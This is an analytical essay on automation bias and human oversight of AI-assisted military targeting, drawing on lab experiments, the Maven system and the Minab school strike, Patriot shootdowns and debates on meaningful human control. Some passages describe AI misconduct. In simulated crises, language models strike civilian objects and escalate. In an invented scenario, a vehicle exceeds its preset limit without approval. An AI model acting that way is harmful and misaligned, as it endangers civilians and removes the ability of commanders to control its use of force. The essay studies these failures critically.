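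The best-known experiment on the question, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that 80 student volunteers took part, in two groups. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, details what is evidently the same experiment. The students used a joystick to follow a moving circle while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges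 and the map never were.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. The aid alone was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the students supervising it added less than one correct response on average.

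A recent experiment with professionals gave a similar result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the reported accuracy rates to those 40 cases.

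| | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated AI alone | 100% | 0% | 28 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

The most experienced radiologists corrected almost half of the machine's mistakes, but they lost nearly all of that gain by departing from correct suggestions. The other two groups did worse than the suggestions alone. The machine's error rate of 30 percent is probably higher than any hospital would accept in a product. With a more accurate machine, the radiologists would have had fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to overrule a correct suggestion.

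People can also fail to benefit from advice that is better than their own judgement. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half the physicians had access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. The physicians who had the model either did not ask it the right questions or did not accept its answers.

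Many other medical studies find that AI advice helps doctors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. But comparing doctors with and without AI doesn't show what a person's approval adds to the machine's recommendation. That requires comparing a person and machine working together against the machine alone. Where the studies above allow that comparison, the person adds little or nothing on average.

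### Conditions that make a reviewer useful

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' results overall, but its wrong estimates led them to abandon correct judgements at a rate of about 7 percent. The time limit did not raise that rate, but it moved the experts' answers closer to the AI's and made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less. Approving a strike is a yes-or-no decision, so an error cannot be slightly smaller, and it is hard to say from this study how many bad approvals a longer review would prevent.

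How much human approval adds also depends on how hard the advice is to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. It adds that the machine's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

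People need independent information to check a machine's advice, but Skitka's students had it and still followed the machine. People may make better use of such information if they commit to an answer before they see the advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used that order. Its participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, had seven or ten seconds to say whether each aircraft they were shown was friendly or hostile. They then saw an opinion attributed to an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In a later version of the experiment, people who received wrong advice from the AI on the easier images gave way to it less than a fifth of the time. Skitka's students, who received the machine's instructions at the same time as the event, followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The tasks differ too much for this to prove anything about the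 order, but a headquarters could easily try it by having an officer record a view of the evidence before the software displays its recommendation.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that a little knowledge of AI can be worse than none. They estimated that people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent in the middle of the range and fell to 16 percent among those with the most background. Some of that switching was sensible, because the advice was right or wrong at random.

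The later version, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gives the best evidence for military training. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, and the results were adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the AI adviser was well tested, while testing made little difference to the civilians.

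The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing, so many civilians had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. Training is a plausible cause, but it is unproven because people were not randomly assigned to West Point and the two surveys were three years apart.

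It did not make the cadets better at accepting correct advice. They kept their first answer despite such advice about as often as the civilians did, in 44.4 percent of trials compared with 45.1 percent, although this measure cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from self-confidence. Rejecting a machine's correct advice can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

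How people are trained seems to affect how often they follow a machine's wrong instructions. In another experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. Those told only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones, and those told that they must check followed 3.31. Those taught about the two kinds of mistake people make with such aids, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. No training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Neither a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made a difference to either kind of error. An army that requires a second signature on each strike may therefore not be doubling the checking.

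The evidence about blame is thinner. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been the more careful pilots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a machine should not harm the careers of people whose employers measure them by throughput, which is sensible advice but not an experimental finding. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. That ought to make refusing a strike the safer choice for an officer, but a commander who counts approved targets gives the officer the opposite incentive.

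Commanders can also cause over-reliance directly. Kahn and colleagues point out that training staff will not help if standing procedures require them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted rather than reviews lasting seconds.

Deference may be weaker outside the laboratory, or may fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool, then drifted back to their old habits. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence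 against copying, but the result would be the same if the doctors had paid the chatbot little attention.

### Which way the advice leans

An officer who let a few of the machine's mistakes through would do limited harm to the policy as a whole if the machine sometimes recommended too many targets and sometimes too few, but the harm would add up if the mistakes all leaned towards force. In that case Aghion and Tirole's α, the degree to which the recommendations match the superior's interests, would be lower than the superior believes, and the superior would be checking too little.

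*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models played the countries and chose their actions turn by turn. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

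A military buyer who chooses between two such models is therefore also choosing, probably without having discussed it, how much danger their recommendations will pose to civilians. Drinkall draws the same conclusion about model selection. But the simulations are weak evidence about any system now in service. The three models were off-the-shelf products that newer ones have since replaced, nobody had adapted them for military work, and no human officer reviewed their choices before the simulated strikes. People did not play the same crises, so the results cannot show whether officers would have been more restrained.

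*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, with language models simulating the same teams. The experts and the models agreed considerably on the broad course of action but differed on particular actions. The models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and how the simulation was set up. When the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, the models' choices did not change significantly. A commander may therefore get much the same answer from such a model whether asking how a cautious staff or a reckless one would respond.

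Which way a system leans seems to depend on the model and the set-up, so an army would have to measure this for the system it intends to use. An approving officer is badly placed to do so, because a single recommendation to strike a doubtful target looks like a judgement call, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations.

### Whether cheap prediction makes judgement more valuable

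Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argue that AI will make people more important in war. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They treat AI as a technology for prediction, which means filling in missing information, such as whether the shape under the netting is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as how many civilian lives destroying a launcher is worth. A machine cannot find that answer in its data, because someone has to set the values first.

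Goldfarb and Lindsay's central argument comes from economics. When something becomes cheap, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap printing makes good editors worth more. If software can propose a thousand targets with the effort once needed for ten, good data about those targets and good judgement about which to attack become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do well where data are plentiful and aims are clear, as in much logistics and administration. They expect it to do badly in command, and automation there to be premature, because data are scarce, enemies try to corrupt the data, and people disagree about the aim.

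This is a strong objection to the idea that a human approver is bound to become a formality, and the experiments don't refute it. Skitka's students and the radiologists did prediction tasks in which each case had a correct answer that a machine might also find. None of them had to decide whether acting on that answer was worthwhile. An officer who adds nothing to the identification of a launcher may still add a great deal by considering whether to hit it while a wedding party is passing.

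Goldfarb and Lindsay explain why an army would be foolish to skimp on human judgement, but Aghion and Tirole explain why a superior with too many proposals and too little time will give less of it to each. Both can be right, in which case an army would need judgement more than ever but get less of it per strike, unless it added people, improved its records and slowed down.

### The Iran war

American officials described the campaign against Iran in terms similar to Goldfarb and Lindsay's. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which conducted the campaign, said that AI helped staff process vast amounts of information while people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

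But the software did much more than predict. According to Klare, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference that Maven helped choose weapons, identified the unit best placed to hit a target and proposed the direction of attack. An officer who approved such a package was accepting several choices, some of which involved judgement. Choosing a smaller bomb, for example, means accepting less military effect to reduce the danger to people nearby.

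Critics say that over-reliance on AI led to targeting errors and unnecessary deaths. Their best evidence that officers approved strikes in bulk is the pace of the campaign, which was more than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That figure does not show how long anyone spent on an approval, because many officers can work at once and planners can approve a fixed site weeks before a war. The time spent preparing target lists is better evidence. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare the lists and check that each target served the operation's objectives. With Maven they did much of this in minutes, according to people familiar with the Pentagon's review who spoke to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

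Fewer people may also have seen each target. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven before the war to match the performance of a targeting operation from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed 20 people, while the 2003 operation had relied on more than 2,000. Most of the people in the earlier operation did work that nobody misses, but any of them might have noticed something wrong.

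*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The system may have improved by 2026, but at those rates a person who examines the images could add far more than the radiologists did.

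### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* recounts the site's history from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. By about 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and markings for children's games. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

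The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. In mid-October it had still not published the report, and an official said the work was continuing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The publicly known findings come from anonymous officials, who told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports the more specific claim that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

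No public finding establishes that an AI system selected the school, and The New Indian Express says the reporting does not establish it either. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that the school was one of them. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. As Hindustan Times reports it, that finding concerns whether the attack was lawful, not what part software played.

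Other accounts blame people. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported from its own sources that the early rush to blame AI had been mistaken. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources later said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency". If so, at least some of the staff did not trust the software blindly but ignored its correct warning, much as the physicians passed over good advice. Bloomberg's officials, however, describe people who expected a warning that never came. Both accounts could be true of different people or software, and without the full report it is impossible to say which failure mattered more.

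The accounts agree that the information needed to spare the school existed but did not change the decision. Zee News, citing the same investigation, reports that the Pentagon had cut the teams that map civilian surroundings and propose less dangerous alternatives, and that none of their members reviewed the site. Officials also said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets.

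This supports Goldfarb and Lindsay on what is valuable, but counts against any hope that armies will provide it because it is valuable. One analyst's observation from 2019 was worth more than the software's speed, but the process had no way of getting it to the officer who approved the strike. The officer had full formal authority. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, however, E was close to zero for this target, and so was e, because the adviser was working from the same wrong record. Their model does not cover the case in which neither the superior nor the adviser knows the truth and the project goes ahead anyway.

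After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for signs that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. They could give officers the independent check they lacked if they draw on sources other than the targeting database, but they could also give officers another reason to assume that someone else has checked the target. Requiring a recent image of the site before a target reaches an approving officer would depend less on anyone's vigilance. At Minab, an image from any year since 2018 could have shown the football field.

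## Limits set in advance for machines that act without approval

An army can set a rule before a strike that no target reaches an approving officer without a recent image, and the rule holds even if the officer is tired or rushed. It can go further and set all the conditions beforehand, so that the machine acts within them and nobody approves the individual act. Scharre and Sayler (2016), writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expect autonomous weapons to work this way over a wide area.

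Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to hunt a missile launcher and expects jamming to cut the drone's communications link. Before take-off, the commander could restrict the drone to vehicles that match a launcher, to one valley, and to the hours between 2 and 4 a.m. The rules of engagement, an army's standing orders on when its forces may shoot, might allow the drone only one shot. The commander could also set conditions for aborting, such as a person within 100 metres of the vehicle.

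Some of these limits are more dependable than others. The drone can check its location with a position fix and the time with a clock, so the limits on valley and hour hold even if its image recognition is poor. The limit on target type is only as good as the recognition. If the drone mistakes a hay lorry for a launcher, it will attack the lorry and, by its own measurements, stay within its orders. A commander who doubts the recognition can compensate by choosing a valley with no farms. Once the link is gone, the commander has an effective say only over the situations that the limits anticipate.

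### How an air-defence battery fires

Air-defence crews have used this arrangement for decades because an incoming missile may leave no time for approval. The US Army's Patriot system, in service since the early 1980s, can fire in two modes. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes the steps in each mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The table adds manual control, the older style, for comparison.

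| Step | Manual | Patriot, semi-automatic | Patriot, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the object | Crew interpret the radar picture | Computer classifies the object and crew add what they know | Same, if the crew have time |
| Judge whether it is a valid target | Crew apply the rules of engagement | Crew apply the rules with the computer's support | Crew can apply the rules, but the computer does not wait for them |
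| Decide | Crew fire or hold | Crew authorise or refuse | Crew can only halt the engagement |
| If the crew do nothing | No launch | No launch | Launch |
| After launch | Depends on the missile | Crew can abort | Crew can abort |

Patriot's engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to engage, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable in a nuclear war, when a country would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets and other traffic, where an object is much easier to misidentify. Its automatic mode also gave crews few points at which they could influence an engagement without stopping it.

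The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for semi-automatic operation, so crews switched to automatic. Patriot's apparent success led the Army to trust that mode. According to Hawley, the Army then put less experienced people in the crews and gave them less training.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

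In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The soldiers sent a coded radio signal that the jet's identification transponder should have answered, but got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

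A person did approve this launch. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) reports that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and that the operator accepted the computer's mistaken identification. The British board of inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) put it at less than 10 seconds, in line with the figure Viteznik used for her five-second rule. The two estimates may measure from different moments. The difference matters because the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had held fire while its flight path changed. The crew might have had time to wait for that in a minute, but perhaps not in ten seconds.

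Much of what the board blamed dated from before the battery detected the Tornado. Patriot's programmers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types found worldwide, not on those Iraq was known to have, and the criteria were so broad that a jet beginning its descent could meet them. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of nearby air traffic. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second type of transponder query. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.

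After this shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby, but they left the control system in automatic mode. About ten days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires if it has a target, and one did. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

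Commanders had added the standby rule to prevent another accident, but it contributed to one. The rule could hold back a launch only while everyone with the power to lift it knew what lifting it would do. The director either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation attributed the accident to operators at two batteries, though the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold them personally responsible. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to end the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair hindsight, since the soldiers did what their training and their commanders had encouraged.

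The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board estimated that, with some 60 batteries operating, there were millions of occasions on which a battery might have observed a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, the two shootdowns would be one error in a million. Few sets of criteria could do much better, which is a good reason to reduce the number of occasions as well. The board therefore recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, a better transponder system and more control for operators.

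The quickest and most drastic change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission against a ballistic missile, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. It removed the danger of another such shootdown but accepted the danger that a missile would get through. As it happened, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

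Slower changes followed. British commanders called for a transponder check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. The U.S. Army (2004) reported changes to hardware, software and procedures. It later added oversight to firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Yet when the Army tested revised software around 2006, Hawley's team saw friendly shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, far too often. Hawley wrote in 2017 that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

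### What makes control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons. Trabucco's essay for the Modern War Institute lists its three elements. People who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed an object as a target, and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible must answer for the outcome. Article 36 also applied the idea to limits set beforehand on when, where and how people use a weapon, and against whom, in a passage quoted in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic.

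Trabucco objects that the law of war already requires the information, and that accountability cannot affect how the weapon behaves because it comes after an attack. On the second point, Trabucco overlooks that a planner who expects to have to explain a strike has a reason to set tighter limits on it.

Roff and Moyes (2016) argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without clearly understanding the situation, has no substantive control. By this test, the soldiers who shot down the Tornado had little control over the launch they approved, because they were relying on a symbol on a screen and the lack of a transponder signal.

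Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, derived three elements of meaningful human control from what its advocates were asking for and how armed forces use weapons today. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. The second is that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The third is that the weapon is designed and tested, and its operators trained, well enough for them to control it effectively. Patriot fell short most plainly on the third. Hawley quotes an Army board's conclusion that the system was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". CNAS (2015) said such elements help explain how people control existing weapons, but took no position on whether states should adopt the concept of meaningful human control. Amoroso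 and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that even the concept's supporters have not settled what it should require.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more demanding account in 2018. Liu and Xu explain in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that it adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines, tracking and tracing.

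Tracking requires the whole system, including its people and procedures, to respond to the human reasons that matter. One can test this by changing the relevant facts and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. A lift door that reopens when someone stands in the way meets the condition, although nobody approves each closing. Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve every act, so a weapon working within preset limits could in principle meet both.

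The reason not to fire on the Tornado was that it was friendly. The British board found that a coded reply from the transponder would have prevented the launch, so the battery did respond to one sign of friendliness. But it was tracking a working transponder as a substitute for friendliness, and when the transponder failed, little else could correct the mistake. Tracking failed more completely with the F/A-18, when the director gave an order intended to prepare for a possible launch and it caused an actual one.

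Tracing is harder to assess because so many people contributed. Hawley lists concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders whose decisions years earlier had put the crews in a poor position. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) follows the problems back to at least 1985, when the manufacturer Raytheon won a contract to modernise the software. The development process put off getting soldiers' feedback until the design was almost finished. Testers had seen the computer misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training never included what they knew. Hawley had described the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992 but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The commanders who could have changed how the system was used trusted it too much.

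The people who understood the danger were not the people with the authority to reduce it, so on a strict reading, tracing failed. Naming one officer as responsible for the battery would have helped only if that officer also knew what Hawley and the testers knew.

### The case for delegation

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that armies should stop aiming for control, which they define as a person directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. They find it paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then restrict them enough to make such control possible. Their alternative is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the risks allowed, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues would give machines orders in the same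 way.

They have two military reasons for this. The first is that an enemy will try to jam communications, and a machine that needs constant supervision becomes useless or uncontrolled when the link fails. The second is that waiting for a person gives up the machine's advantage in speed. They also do not accept that delegation leaves nobody responsible, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the machine's use, and the military unit as a whole can answer for it.

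Hawley has criticised Patriot's automatic mode for years, but still thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Such a salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried to approve each shot, so the crew could do harm by trusting the machine too little.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an invented mission in which a robotic vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital through contested country. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent, and carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and going around it would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message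 that doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it.

The story is meant to show delegation working well, and for an ambulance it does. A human driver would probably have done the same, and waiting for permission could have killed the patient. But the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it, and the commander approved this only afterwards. If an armed drone treated the edge of its valley the same way, the edge would not reliably confine it. An army that delegates therefore has to say which limits a machine may exceed for the mission and which it may never exceed. Arguably, a machine should never exceed any limit on where, when or how often it may use force.

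The comparison with human subordinates also has limits, as Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge. They accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. A lieutenant who receives vague orders can fill the gaps from years of shared training and a sense of what the commander would never want. Hepworth and colleagues hope to give machines something similar through carefully designed constraints and preferences. They do not try to predict each action, which they concede may be impossible.

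American military planners have moved in a similar direction, at least for the future. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine on how its forces choose targets. Bloomberg reviewed the text and quoted a new chapter on the future of targeting in a report carried by NDTV. The planners contrast today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a shift from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. The planners also say that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

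According to Bloomberg, they argue mainly that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it, and that commanders will need it to keep their advantage. They also warn against relying on AI output without human oversight and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not provide. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever tools they use.

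A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement is compatible with the new chapter if it describes present practice, though people could disagree about which decisions are "critical".

The Pentagon is also planning a new headquarters for such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, although setting it up requires legislation. The headquarters could combine the technical knowledge and the authority that were separate in the Patriot case. But its approved mission emphasises building uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply, and Patriot's history suggests that crew training can fall behind when an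 army rushes to use a new capability.

### When events do not fit the limits

People who write limits in advance have to guess what will happen, and a wrong guess can be fatal. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that then killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Ding recounts that the computer's timing error grew the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not hurry to install it because they assumed no crew would run the computer for that long. The computer could run safely only for a limited time, but nothing enforced that limit.

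Better foresight would have prevented that accident, but Scharre argues that designers cannot foresee every interaction in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, so some accidents are inevitable. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had protection against earthquakes, loss of power and waves up to 30 feet high. In 2011, one earthquake both cut the power and caused waves of more than 40 feet, which disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators.

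Limits on area, time and number of shots are better protection against unforeseen events than a rule to hold fire when something is unfamiliar, because they don't depend on the machine correctly identifying what it encounters. Defenders of delegation can point to such a rule, and can add that human subordinates meet unforeseen events too. But *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that targeting software trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another. The rule gives little protection against these errors, which an opponent can also cause deliberately by disguising targets or corrupting data.

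A faulty machine is also likely to have many copies. Scharre points out that a whole fleet running the same software may make the same mistake at once, whereas people in the same situation make different mistakes. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking the wrong target. The army should expect one wrong attack per operation on average, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance of more than ten wrong attacks in one operation is about one in a hundred million. If a single shared fault causes them all, one operation in a thousand will produce a thousand wrong attacks. A test that measures only the average error rate would not reveal the difference. Commanders could reduce the danger by limiting how many drones run the same version of the software, or how many may fire before a person has looked at the first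 results.

ARI expects automation bias and the machine's speed to make oversight by a supervisor on the loop ineffective as well. The Patriot evidence mostly supports this. Hawley says that people are very poor at monitoring an automatic system for hours and then intervening correctly, and concludes that a system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice. But better training might help more than ARI's argument allows. Hawley recommends that crews learn from experience when to distrust the system, practise on hard cases instead of routine drills, and help shape the design while it can still change. The Army had only partly adopted these ideas by 2017, so its record cannot show whether they would be enough.

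### Two automated forces

A commander can set limits only for their own side's machines. Suppose two rival navies send uncrewed ships into the same strait. One navy programs its ships to jam any radar that locks on to them. The other programs its ships to treat jamming as the start of an attack and respond with missiles. Each rule is defensible by itself, but with both in place, a routine radar lock could lead to jamming and then a missile launch within seconds, even though neither government had decided to fight. Neither navy could have found this problem by testing its own ships, because it would not know the other's rule.

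The evidence that autonomous weapons would cause unintended escalation is much thinner than the evidence about Patriot. Scharre lists such escalation among the possible results of a failure across a fleet. Ding describes a thought experiment in which the political scientist Michael Horowitz re-examined the Cuban Missile Crisis with autonomous ships added, and gave much attention to accidents with systems that people cannot control. Trading programs did amplify one another's actions in the Flash Crash, but that evidence comes from a financial market.

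A third Patriot incident from 2003 was a small example of the first steps. A Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot, who believed the battery was hostile, fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. The pilot was human, and because both parties were on the same side, there was no enemy commander to order a reply. If the two forces had been enemies and both had followed automatic rules, they might have fired more missiles.

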